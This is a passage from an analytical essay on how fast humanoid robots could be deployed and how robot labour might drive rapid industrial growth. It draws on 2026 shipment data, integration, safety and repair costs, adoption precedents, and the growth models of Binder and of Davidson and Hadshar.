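Robots would also compete with other uses of AI for the same chips. Stratechery quotes a TSMC executive as saying that cloud companies arranged their power supplies years ago and now see TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Robot owners could probably outbid many of these companies. Thirty robots sharing a server, each working at half human speed half the time, would do about $2 million worth of work a year at $30 an hour. After maintenance, electricity, supervision and wear, about $580,000 would remain to pay for the server, roughly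 four times what Binder assumes a server earns in rent today.

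## From finished robots to working fleets

A finished robot does no work until its owner has installed it and taught it a job, and it needs supervision and repair for as long as it runs. Fewer than one in five of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories or warehouses. If output doubled every six months, a six-month delay between leaving the factory and starting work would mean that half of all the robots ever made were not yet working.

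### Who bought humanoids in 2026

Market researchers disagree about how many humanoids companies sold and what buyers do with them. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000. Over 60% were for entertainment, research and data production (guiding robots through tasks to create training data for AI models). Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. Manufacturing and warehousing together received about 4,000 robots, including those in pilot projects.

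The research firm IDC gives a similar breakdown but a higher total of nearly 25,000 robots, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). About 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and "government data centers", which probably means centres for collecting training data. That share was 83.8% a year earlier. For 2025 as a whole, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) attributes more than 85% of deployments to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Entertainment was the largest use that year, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

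By contrast, Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of first-half shipments as industrial and commercial, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

| Count | Period | Humanoids shipped | Reported uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | over 18,000 | Over 85% performances, education, data collection and tours |
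| IDC, as reported by Koetsier | First half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 | About 69% laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 | Over 60% entertainment, research and data; 19% service; 18% factories and warehouses |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | about 19,000 | Over 70% industrial and commercial |

Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and warehousing shares total only 37%, so the two firms must define their categories differently. A robot that hands out medicine in an unstaffed pharmacy while collecting training data could count as either commercial use or data production. Counterpoint's figures are more useful for estimating industrial work because the firm lists manufacturing separately.

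Even robots designed for work may not be used for it. IFR secretary general Susanne Bieller said many of the 7,000 full-size humanoids in its 2025 count did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies generating AI training data, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. She said carmakers, among the main early adopters, were piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants.

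Industrial uses brought in 9% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and only 15.7 million yuan (about $2.2 million) came from clearly industrial settings, according to Sina's *人形机器人第一股宇树科技上市后的三道必答题* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's prospectus. That equals the price of about 160 of its G1 humanoids at the original 99,000 yuan each. Ifeng's *宇树要上市了，它是怎么赚到钱的* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, most humanoids on the market are still being tested for possible uses.

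UBTECH depends much more on industrial customers. Full-size humanoids and related services brought in 590.3 million yuan ($87.6 million) in the first half of 2026, or 46.5% of its revenue, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026), a Russian news article. In industry, the robots move, load and sort goods, using both AI models and remote control. The company still made a net loss of 339 million yuan, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Counterpoint reports that UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series to 5,000. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half, so it would need to sell more than 4,000 in the second half to reach that target.

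In *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, an article for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Li (2026) describes mass production as outrunning proven demand. Unitree still sold more than 95% of what it made in the first nine months of 2025, according to 蔡 (2026) in *宇樹科技申請IPO 拚陸「人形機器人」第一股*, so unsold robots are not necessarily piling up. But buyers may not keep ordering if the robots don't earn back their cost, so Li considers reliable, low-cost work the next test.

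Capacity is growing faster than orders at some companies. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, has made only a few hundred robots and has about 1,000 orders, but says it could deliver 5,000 in 2026, according to Republic World's *China Can Build Humanoids at Scale*. Unitree plans to build capacity for 75,000 humanoids a year, more than five times the annual rate implied by Counterpoint's estimate of its first-half shipments.

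State spending also makes demand hard to judge. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley as saying that orders placed in China in 2025 were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in total, and that many came from state-owned companies for use in power plants, data centres or entertainment. Such buyers may accept robots that don't yet pay for themselves.

Unitree's growth has already slowed. Its listing announcement (2026) gives average growth of 227% a year from 2023 to 2025. The Standard's *Unitree swings to profit of 274m yuan in H1* (2026) reports that revenue rose 48.5% in the first half of 2026, and that the company blamed the slower pace partly on cooler enthusiasm for the industry and stronger competition. Some slowing is normal as a company gets bigger, and Unitree has also cut its prices.

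### Installing a robot and teaching it a job

An industrial arm arrives without most of what it needs to do a job. Engineers first design a gripper, fixtures to hold the parts and a way to deliver them. They prepare the floor and power supply, then connect the arm's controller to nearby machines and the factory's software. Next they program the motions and test the arm and its surrounding equipment, together called a cell, until the cell keeps pace with the production line. A cell typically takes several months from order to production, and a line with hundreds of robots can take more than a year.

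This work usually costs more than the robot. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) gives the market value of industrial robot installations as $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,076 robots installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 each. In the mid-2010s, IFR estimated that complete systems, including software, other equipment and engineering, were worth about three times as much as the robots alone. If that ratio still holds, a $31,000 robot needs another $62,000 of integration, two-thirds of the total budget. Falling robot prices may have pushed the ratio higher since then.

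Humanoids would have to be much cheaper to install. The earlier estimate of a 12-month payback for a $30,000 robot with a shared supervisor left out installation. Adding $60,000 for integration would extend the payback to about three years, which is as long as Todd expects the robot to last. The owner could reuse the fixtures and software, so the full integration cost would apply only to the first robot at each station.

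A humanoid should need less new equipment because it can use shelves, trolleys and doors made for people. But it still needs charging points, a reliable network and training on the task, and its owner may have to rearrange the workstation. Leju's thousands of practice grasps show how much training even a simple loading job can take. The consultancy Deloitte lists poor data quality and incompatibility with older systems among the main obstacles to robots in general, and expects growth to stay modest unless the industry removes them.

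According to *IFR*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the Chinese battery maker CATL put a robot on its production line to fit connectors, and it completely replaced manual labour at that step and was more than 99% accurate. A factory with many identical stations could copy the software and physical setup from one to the next.

The cost of delay depends on how fast output is growing. If the total number of robots ever made doubles at a steady pace and every robot starts work after the same delay, then:

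share of robots made that have started work = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time of output | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 98 months | 98% | 96% | 92% |

The bottom row uses Denain and Rivière's doubling time for industrial arms. Output of these arms grows so slowly that a year's delay makes little difference. The top row uses the recent pace of growth for humanoids, at which the same delay would leave three-quarters of them waiting to start work. The formula ignores retirements and robots that never find a use.

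Installation would also take a large workforce. If each robot took 100 hours to install and commission, 10 million robots a year would require a billion hours of work, or 500,000 full-time people. At 10 hours each, 50,000 people would be enough. Both installation times are assumptions, and the actual time would depend on how much of the setup owners could copy from earlier installations. Capable AI could do much of the planning and programming, but someone would still have to prepare the site.

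Supervision takes even more people at first. With one supervisor for every ten robots, a fleet of 10 million running around the clock would need a million supervisors on duty at any moment, or about 4.4 million employees working ordinary hours. If one person could supervise 90 robots, the number of employees would fall to about 490,000.

### Safety rules for robots that can fall

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and the second covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding machines. A safe arm can still hold a sharp part or trap someone against a wall, so whoever installs it has to assess the risks of the whole job. A fence or sensor can keep people away, or the robot can limit its speed and force so that contact does not injure anyone. Moving the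 arm to a different job requires a new assessment.

These rules rely on the fact that an arm bolted to the floor can stop safely. An emergency stop cuts the power and brakes lock the joints, so the arm stays where it is. A two-legged humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it may collapse if an emergency stop cuts its power. A robot that weighs as much as an adult could badly hurt anyone it falls on, and it might also drop what it is carrying.

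ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance, and its committee was still drafting it in 2025. Such a standard has to define how a robot can stop safely, for example by crouching before it switches off, how to test what happens when it slips or someone pushes it, and how much space people should leave around it. In January 2026 IFR called for humanoids to meet ISO safety standards and for clear liability rules, according to The Robot Report. In September IFR still listed safety standards among the challenges limiting widespread adoption.

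AI control makes approval harder even for robots that cannot fall. An inspector can test an arm with a fixed program because it repeats the same motion, but a robot that chooses its own movements may respond differently to a new object or a person in an unexpected place. IFR warns that this autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight much more complex. A software update that makes a robot better at its job could also change how it behaves near people. If every update needed new approval at every site, large fleets would lose much of the benefit of shared learning.

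Until the rules are settled, owners can fence off legged robots, though this loses part of the benefit of a machine that can work among people. Another option is to replace the legs with a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. IDC expects wheeled humanoids to be among the fastest-growing types, at about 120% a year to 2030, partly because they are more stable. They would suit factories and data centres but not most building sites, where the ground is rough and human crews work nearby.

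### Repairing ten million robots

Suppose a fleet of 10 million robots runs around the clock with 70% uptime, and each robot needs one repair per 1,000 working hours:

10 million robots × 24 hours × 70% = 168 million working hours a day

168 million ÷ 1,000 = 168,000 repairs a day

If each repair takes a technician four hours, including travel and testing, the fleet needs about 123,000 full-time technicians. That is about the top of Denain and Rivière's range for the workforce needed to make 10 million robots a year. If the robots worked a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 38,000 repairs a day and 28,000 technicians.

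No published measurement gives a repair rate for humanoids in regular work, so the 1,000 hours are only an illustration. Kommersant reports Figure AI's claim that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in, which may be the longest relevant run. If the robots took turns at one station and none needed a repair, the run would show with 95% confidence that they average no more than one repair per 67 working hours. Showing that they average no more than one per 1,000 hours, with the same confidence, would take 3,000 working hours without a repair.

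Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, considers a much worse rate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. He argues that a robot would not be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. The table compares this rate with better and worse ones.

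| Working hours between repairs | Repairs a day for 10 million robots | Technicians at 4 hours per repair |
|---|---|---|
| 67 (the limit from Figure's run) | 2.5 million | 1.8 million |
| 118 (one week at 70% uptime) | 1.4 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 168,000 | 123,000 |
| 10,000 | 16,800 | 12,000 |

Repairs also take robots out of service. If each repair took two days, including the wait for parts, and each robot needed one every 1,000 hours, about 340,000 robots would be out of service at any time. If robots broke down weekly, the number would be almost 2.9 million. Repairs would then take up nearly all of the 30% of hours in which the robots are not working, leaving hardly any time to charge them.

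Todd allows $9,900 a year to maintain a $30,000 robot, which looks adequate at the illustrative breakdown rate. A robot that works about 6,100 hours a year would need six repairs, leaving about $1,600 for each. If it broke down every week, there would be only $190 per repair, too little for most replacement actuators.

Makers of conventional robot arms commonly claim tens of thousands of hours between failures, which suggests that electric motors and gears can last. But a humanoid has several times as many joints, carries its own battery and can fall over. If a robot has 40 actuators, each failing on average once in 40,000 hours, and any one failure can stop it, the robot will fail about once every 1,000 hours. Swappable arms and hands would shorten repairs, since a technician could replace a limb on site and send the broken one to a workshop.

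The robots' location also matters. One workshop can serve thousands of robots in a large factory complex, but robots spread over hundreds of solar farms would need travelling technicians or a stock of spares at every site. Lee makes a related point about tasks that robots can't do. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, that person has to be at that mine.

### Hired labour or a new technology

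Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He doesn't think such a prototype exists yet. He bases his estimate partly on Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed to him ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major technical breakthrough. He also cites driverless taxis, which work but still need years of factory building and regulatory approval before they can replace most human-driven taxis.

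Lee also expects cheaper fixed machines to do 90% of the work in many tasks, with a person bringing them the parts, so people and robots may keep working together for a long time.

Cotra thinks poor control software limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful much faster than new hardware could. She also asks whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend once robots had good enough bodies and output was doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably with volume, but says it is harder to predict when robots will become reliable and simple to repair.

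Binder argues that AI workers would spread more like skilled labourers joining an economy than like cars or trains. Someone who can already do a job doesn't need a new kind of workplace, and a robot with similar skills could read the instructions, watch a colleague and start work. He adds that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. In his view, slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion.

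American employers hire about 5 million people a month, so if robots were as easy to take on as employees, as Binder's analogy implies, the United States alone could absorb 10 million in two months. Capable AI would remove much of the training and integration work, but robots would still need charging stations, spare parts and certification that they won't fall on people nearby. The analogy therefore fits a robot's software better than its hardware, and Binder himself says it applies particularly to software.

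Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows how quickly a fleet can grow once the software works. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but by its own figures had only about 700 cars in mid-2024. By November 2025 it had about 2,500, having doubled its fleet roughly every eight months. Amazon, which bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, had about 15,000 robots in its warehouses at the end of 2014 and a million in mid-2025, so the number doubled every 21 months on average.

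The next table applies these rates to a stock of humanoids that grows from 50,000, slightly more than manufacturers had made by mid-2026, to 100 million. That growth takes 11 doublings. The third row uses the 21% rise in sales of professional transport and logistics robots that IFR reports for 2025.

| Precedent | Doubling time | Years from 50,000 to 100 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis, 2024–2025 | 8 months | 7.5 |
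| Amazon's warehouse robots, 2014–2025 | 21 months | 19 |
| Annual sales of professional logistics robots, 2025 | 44 months | 40 |

The results for Waymo and Amazon fall close to the two ends of Lee's range. His forecast requires the number of robots to double every 11 to 22 months for one or two decades, which is demanding even though the forecast can sound cautious. Waymo's recent growth is faster than the forecast requires, but a fleet of a few thousand cars can grow faster than one of several million. Amazon's record covers a longer period and more robots, but Amazon had easy conditions because it owned both the robots and the buildings and could design each to suit the other.

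Neither Amazon nor Waymo faced a demand shock like the one assumed here. Amazon needed only as many robots as its warehouses could use, so its growth may reflect demand for deliveries more than how fast robots could be installed. Waymo spent most of its early years making its software reliable. Lee recalls that the software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Binder assumes that AI is already capable, so in his scenario that stage is over before the boom begins. Waymo's growth since 2020 is therefore a better test of his view. Even with working software, the company took about four years to reach a thousand cars.

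Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong, because people could redesign machines to suit robots with clumsy hands. Counterpoint counted nearly four times as many shipments in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and IDC's average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000. That meets part of his test. But he also wants to see robots that are easy to repair and that take over a growing share of jobs, and most of the new humanoids went to stages, classrooms and laboratories.

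A few years of slow adoption would matter a lot in a forecast that ends in 2030. If robot output doubled every year and each robot took two years to start useful work, three-quarters of the robots made by 2030 would not yet be working. Binder calls such a delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI, AI that can do the work humans do, will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast that covers decades.

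## Robots that build more robots

The estimates so far assume that people build the robots, so the supply of workers limits how fast the number of robots can rise. If robots could do that work themselves, every batch would help to make the next one. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that the number of robots might then double in about a year at first. Binder uses US industrial statistics to get a similar doubling time for a whole economy. But his figure rises to two or three years once he allows for construction delays, costlier raw materials and consumption. Today's economy would also need several years of rebuilding before it could grow even that fast.

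### The feedback loop

Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. A country that doubled its number of factories today would soon run out of people to staff them. Robots would remove this limit because factories can make them. An economy could then put most of its output into more factories, more power stations and more robots to run them.

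Davidson and Hadshar describe a network of factories that make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole can produce everything in it, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoids, but, like Binder, they expect most later robots to have other designs.

With unchanged technology, such a network would grow at a constant percentage rate, like savings at a fixed interest rate. That rate rises only if the machines also become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar study both effects, while Binder's main model leaves out the second.

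Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later and be slower than rapid progress in AI software. A company that has trained an AI system can run millions of copies at once, but making millions of robots takes years. They also guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

### Ten times the output from human workers

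"The Industrial Explosion" divides an AI-driven industrial boom into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace those workers, and factories run without human labour. In the third, which is far more speculative, extremely small machines build things on the scale of atoms.

For the first stage they imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones, so that AI can watch each job and give advice as it happens. AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. They multiply three gains:

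2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that three factors could together raise output tenfold within a few years. The first comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second reflects a threefold gap between top firms and average ones. The third assumes that office workers move to manual jobs after AI takes over their own.

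Tenfold is probably too high. The best firms may do well partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two factors may count some of the gain twice. Binder uses a much smaller gap between plants. In his figures, an American plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

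Equipment is also a limit. Binder's growth rates imply that running existing machines every hour of the week would only slightly more than double American industrial output, so a tenfold rise would require many new power stations, mines and factories. AI-directed workers could build them, but the second stage is supposed to save the time this would take.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. They estimate the doubling time in two ways.

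The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Their note prints billions, but only trillions make sense.)

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing could replace its entire capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think the cost of human labour and the time needed to build complex factories would lengthen this, but that running day and night would roughly offset the delay. They get from two years to a year or less only by assuming that superhuman management would cut the time by a factor of two to four.

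The calculation also leaves out compounding. If new factories started producing at once and reinvested their own output, the two-year estimate would fall to about 1.4 years (ln 2 × 2.1). On the other hand, the calculation ignores wear and covers only manufacturing. A self-sufficient network also has to build power stations and mines, which need more capital for each dollar of output.

The second method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for another humanoid, much like the payback calculation for a robot's owner. The inputs are:

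| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Pay of an American manual worker | $40,000 a year |
| Gain from working day and night | 3 times |
| Gain from working as well as the best people | 2 times |
| Value of one robot's work | $240,000 a year |
| Cost of a robot | $100,000 |
| Time to earn that cost | 5 months |

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. Today's price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. A robot population that doubled every two years would have to pay for its factories in two years, which could multiply that part of the price by five. Even if the whole $100,000 price went toward the factory, the robot would then cost $500,000. It would earn $480,000 in two years, so a doubling time of about two years roughly breaks even. They then halve the result, assuming AI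 removes the cost of engineers and managers, which again gives about a year.

This method's weakness is that it values robot labour at human wages. A million robots might each do work worth $240,000 a year, but a billion would push wages down, and their earnings couldn't buy more steel or gearboxes than had been produced. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the first. For the real world, they estimate a first doubling time "on the order of a few years", which is more cautious than the result of either method.

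### How doubling could speed up

If robots and their factories became twice as easy to make, the same machines could produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon this would happen from experience curves, the cost trends Todd uses to forecast robot prices. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. Halving takes 1 to 10 doublings in chemicals and 2 to 10 in energy. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of one doubling but doesn't publish its data. At Todd's rate of a 20% fall per doubling, halving would take about three doublings.

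They settle on one to five doublings. The table shows the results for this range if the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves each time costs halve.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for robots to multiply about 1,000-fold | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | less than a day |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6½ weeks |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| Costs never fall | 10 years | 1 year |

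The top row is physically absurd, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a limit. They take days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time for complex machines, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also concede that one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold back everything else.

Past cost reductions may not carry over to self-reproducing machines at all, because much of the progress behind experience curves saved labour, often by using more equipment. Binder calculates from old US statistics that if labour were free, the economy could have grown more than twice as fast with the production methods of 1947 as with those of 2017. By this measure, technical progress between those years reduced how fast the economy could reproduce its own equipment.

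### A two-industry example

Binder's model replaces prices and wages with a record of what each industry needs from the others. This record is an input-output table, with a row for each product and a column for each industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machine work that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

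A second set of tables lists the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Together, the two sets give the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its surplus output.

An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Power plants make electricity, and machine works make the one kind of machine that both industries use.

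- Making one machine takes one unit of electricity.
- To make one machine a year, a machine works needs 0.5 machines as equipment.
- To make one unit of electricity a year, a power plant needs 1.5 machines.

Producing one machine a year therefore requires 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 machines. An economy with 25 machines in the machine works and 75 in the power plants makes 50 new ones a year. If 10 old machines wear out in that time, the total rises from 100 to 140, a growth rate of 40%.

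Growth depends on the mix of machines as much as on the total. If the same economy split its machines equally between power plants and machine works, the plants could supply only 33 units of electricity, enough to make 33 machines. Ten of those would be replacements, so the economy would grow by 23%, and most of the equipment in the machine works would stand idle. The fastest way to fix this would be to put new machines into power plants until the plants held three-quarters of the total.

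Now suppose robots take over from the workers, and that making one machine a year requires robots worth 0.1 machines.

| Case | Machines tied up per machine made each year | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 2.0 | 40% |
| Robots do the work | 2.1 | 38% |
| Robots cost ten times as much | 3.0 | 23% |
| Free labour, power plants need half as many machines | 1.25 | 70% |

Ordinary robot costs barely affect the growth rate because robots are a small part of the equipment. Power plants are the largest part, so improving them has a large effect.

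Binder does the same calculation with 398 industries. In symbols, if x lists the output of each industry, then:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Ax is what production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The Von Neumann rate is the highest g that satisfies the equation with no negative outputs, and the solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain it.

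### Binder's inputs and results

The tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* describe American production methods in 2017. Binder keeps those methods but replaces the workers with AI and robots. Every job requires computing power from a data centre, which he estimates with the same assumptions about brains and servers that he uses elsewhere. Manual jobs also require $30,000 robots, each of which he assumes replaces about four full-time workers.

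His results depend on how many hours a week the equipment runs. The rates are continuous, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

| Use of equipment | Free labour | $30,000 robots and central computing cost | Both ten times as expensive | Doubling time, central case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
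| Round the clock with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because machines would still have to cool down and change tools. He finds similar rates for other rich countries. He could not find reliable data for China, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment. This gap is important because China installs most of the world's industrial robots.

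At the half speed and 70% uptime assumed earlier, one robot replaces about 1.5 workers instead of four, so the economy needs almost three times as many robots. Interpolating between Binder's columns, and raising computing costs in proportion, gives growth of roughly 0.5 a year instead of 0.56 at present use, and about 0.7 instead of 0.79 with round-the-clock use. Robots with this performance would still support a doubling time of around a year.

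In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in costs cuts the growth rate by about 40% and lengthens the doubling time at present use from 1.2 to 2.1 years. That is a larger effect than he suggests in his summary for general readers, where he says such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

The headline rates also assume that new buildings work immediately, that raw materials stay as cheap as they are now, and that nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes these assumptions one after another:

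| Assumptions | Growth at present use | Growth round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to start work and buildings 6 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Final doubling time | 3 years | 2.2 years |

The six months for buildings is an average wait. It corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders use up materials gradually. A year is realistic for a factory in China, but large data centres and chip plants take two to three years.

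### Getting there from today's economy

Even these rates apply only to an economy with the right mix of industries, and the United States is far from that mix. To reach it, construction would have to grow from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

Binder models the change as if a single planner decided where each industry's output should go. The planner keeps consumption at today's level and invests the rest in growth. The quickest way to reach almost any distant target is to shift first towards the mix of industries that grows fastest, then turn to the target at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because it resembles a driver's detour to reach a motorway. Binder groups the economy into 71 industries to keep the calculation manageable.

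He measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy. Before construction delays, it grows as follows:

| Output of utilities | Equipment used as at present | Equipment used round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity output grows more slowly because the industry is already large, which leaves less room to divert resources into it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment.

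Delays lengthen the first doubling. If new equipment takes an average of half a year to start working and half of all output is reinvested, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. Binder's most plausible combinations give four to five years for the first doubling, but all of them assume round-the-clock operation. With 30% reinvested and a full year's wait, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

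Converting old buildings and machines would help little. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of the surplus is in housing, shops and hospitals, which people still use and would make poor factories. Binder finds that conversion would save a few months at most, even if it lost nothing.

Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machine tools and construction workers. In the early years, this would make physical goods more expensive, and factories might hire more people rather than fewer.

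### The robot population

In Binder's model, if equipment runs round the clock, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. These figures cover only the US economy and leave out construction delays, which would push both dates back.

The assumption that one robot does the work of four people matters more for the number of robots than for the growth rate. Replacing 100 million manual workers takes about 23 million robots at full speed and uptime, but 65 million at half speed and 70% uptime. Binder's path is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much robot work the economy would need, but it could understate the number of robots by a factor of almost three.

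The model also can't show a shortage of one particular part. Binder represents the robot industry as a mix of broad industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Strain wave gears count as machinery, so in the model any growth in machinery supplies more of them. The limits on gears and advanced chips described earlier therefore still apply.

### Why robots take up so little capital

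US manufacturing has about 13 million workers and $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, or more than $400,000 per worker. On Binder's assumptions, replacing one manual worker takes a quarter of a $30,000 robot, or $7,500, plus about $3,300 of data centre. If robots worked at half the assumed speed and ran only 70% of the time, the robot cost per worker replaced would rise to about $20,000, which is still only 5% of the value of the buildings and equipment per worker.

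A fleet of 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, just over 1% of the country's fixed assets. In the fastest-growing economy, robot making accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Most of the work of growing the economy is making the steel, buildings, machine tools and power supplies that the robots would use.

Energy is the slowest part to reproduce. Binder defines an industry's payback time as the time its equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. If solar panels supplied all the energy, electricity would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, compared with four weeks for machine tools and ten days for computing. An economy that relies on those panels can't grow faster than the reciprocal of that payback time, about 0.64 a year, however cheap its robots are.

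### Running short of oil and ore

Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average ore now contains about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900, and Binder estimates that in an economy five times today's size, each tonne of copper would take twice as much mining equipment. But even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining all needed five times as much equipment, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the growth rate would fall only from about 0.79 to 0.78 a year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

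Oil is a more serious limit. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If extracting oil and gas took five times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.58. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

At costs projected for 2030, an economy that switched to electricity would grow at 0.50 a year with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. It would double in about a year and a half, ignoring construction delays. Binder has since agreed that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is optimistic.

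### How much faster it could go

The model is cautious partly because it assumes that technology doesn't change. In the third part of his series, Binder still uses only methods that exist or have existed, but chooses them to suit robots. Removing offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, which the new economy doesn't need, raises the growth rate from about 0.7 to 0.88 a year, with delays included. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and a shift towards methods that use more labour would raise it to between 1.3 and 1.4. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

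The last of these changes would increase the number of robots. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill with five. The older mill needs less equipment per ton of steel, so it is the better choice when labour is almost free, but it requires building ten times as many worker-equivalents. The faster Binder's economy grows this way, the more it depends on a large supply of cheap robots.

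In his fourth part, Binder looks for the limits of energy supply with better technology. Today's solar farms contain a lot of material that helps them last for decades, but in an economy that doubles every few months, panels that last one year would be enough. He designs a system of very thin panels, storage and 1,000 km of power lines that would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. After adding the energy to build the factories and the time to move materials, he concludes that energy alone would still allow a doubling time of ten days to a month.

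Binder's figure is close to the biological limit that Davidson and Hadshar use, but the two estimates measure different things. His is a bound on one industry, and the design relies on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He thinks production of robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer.

### How much people would consume

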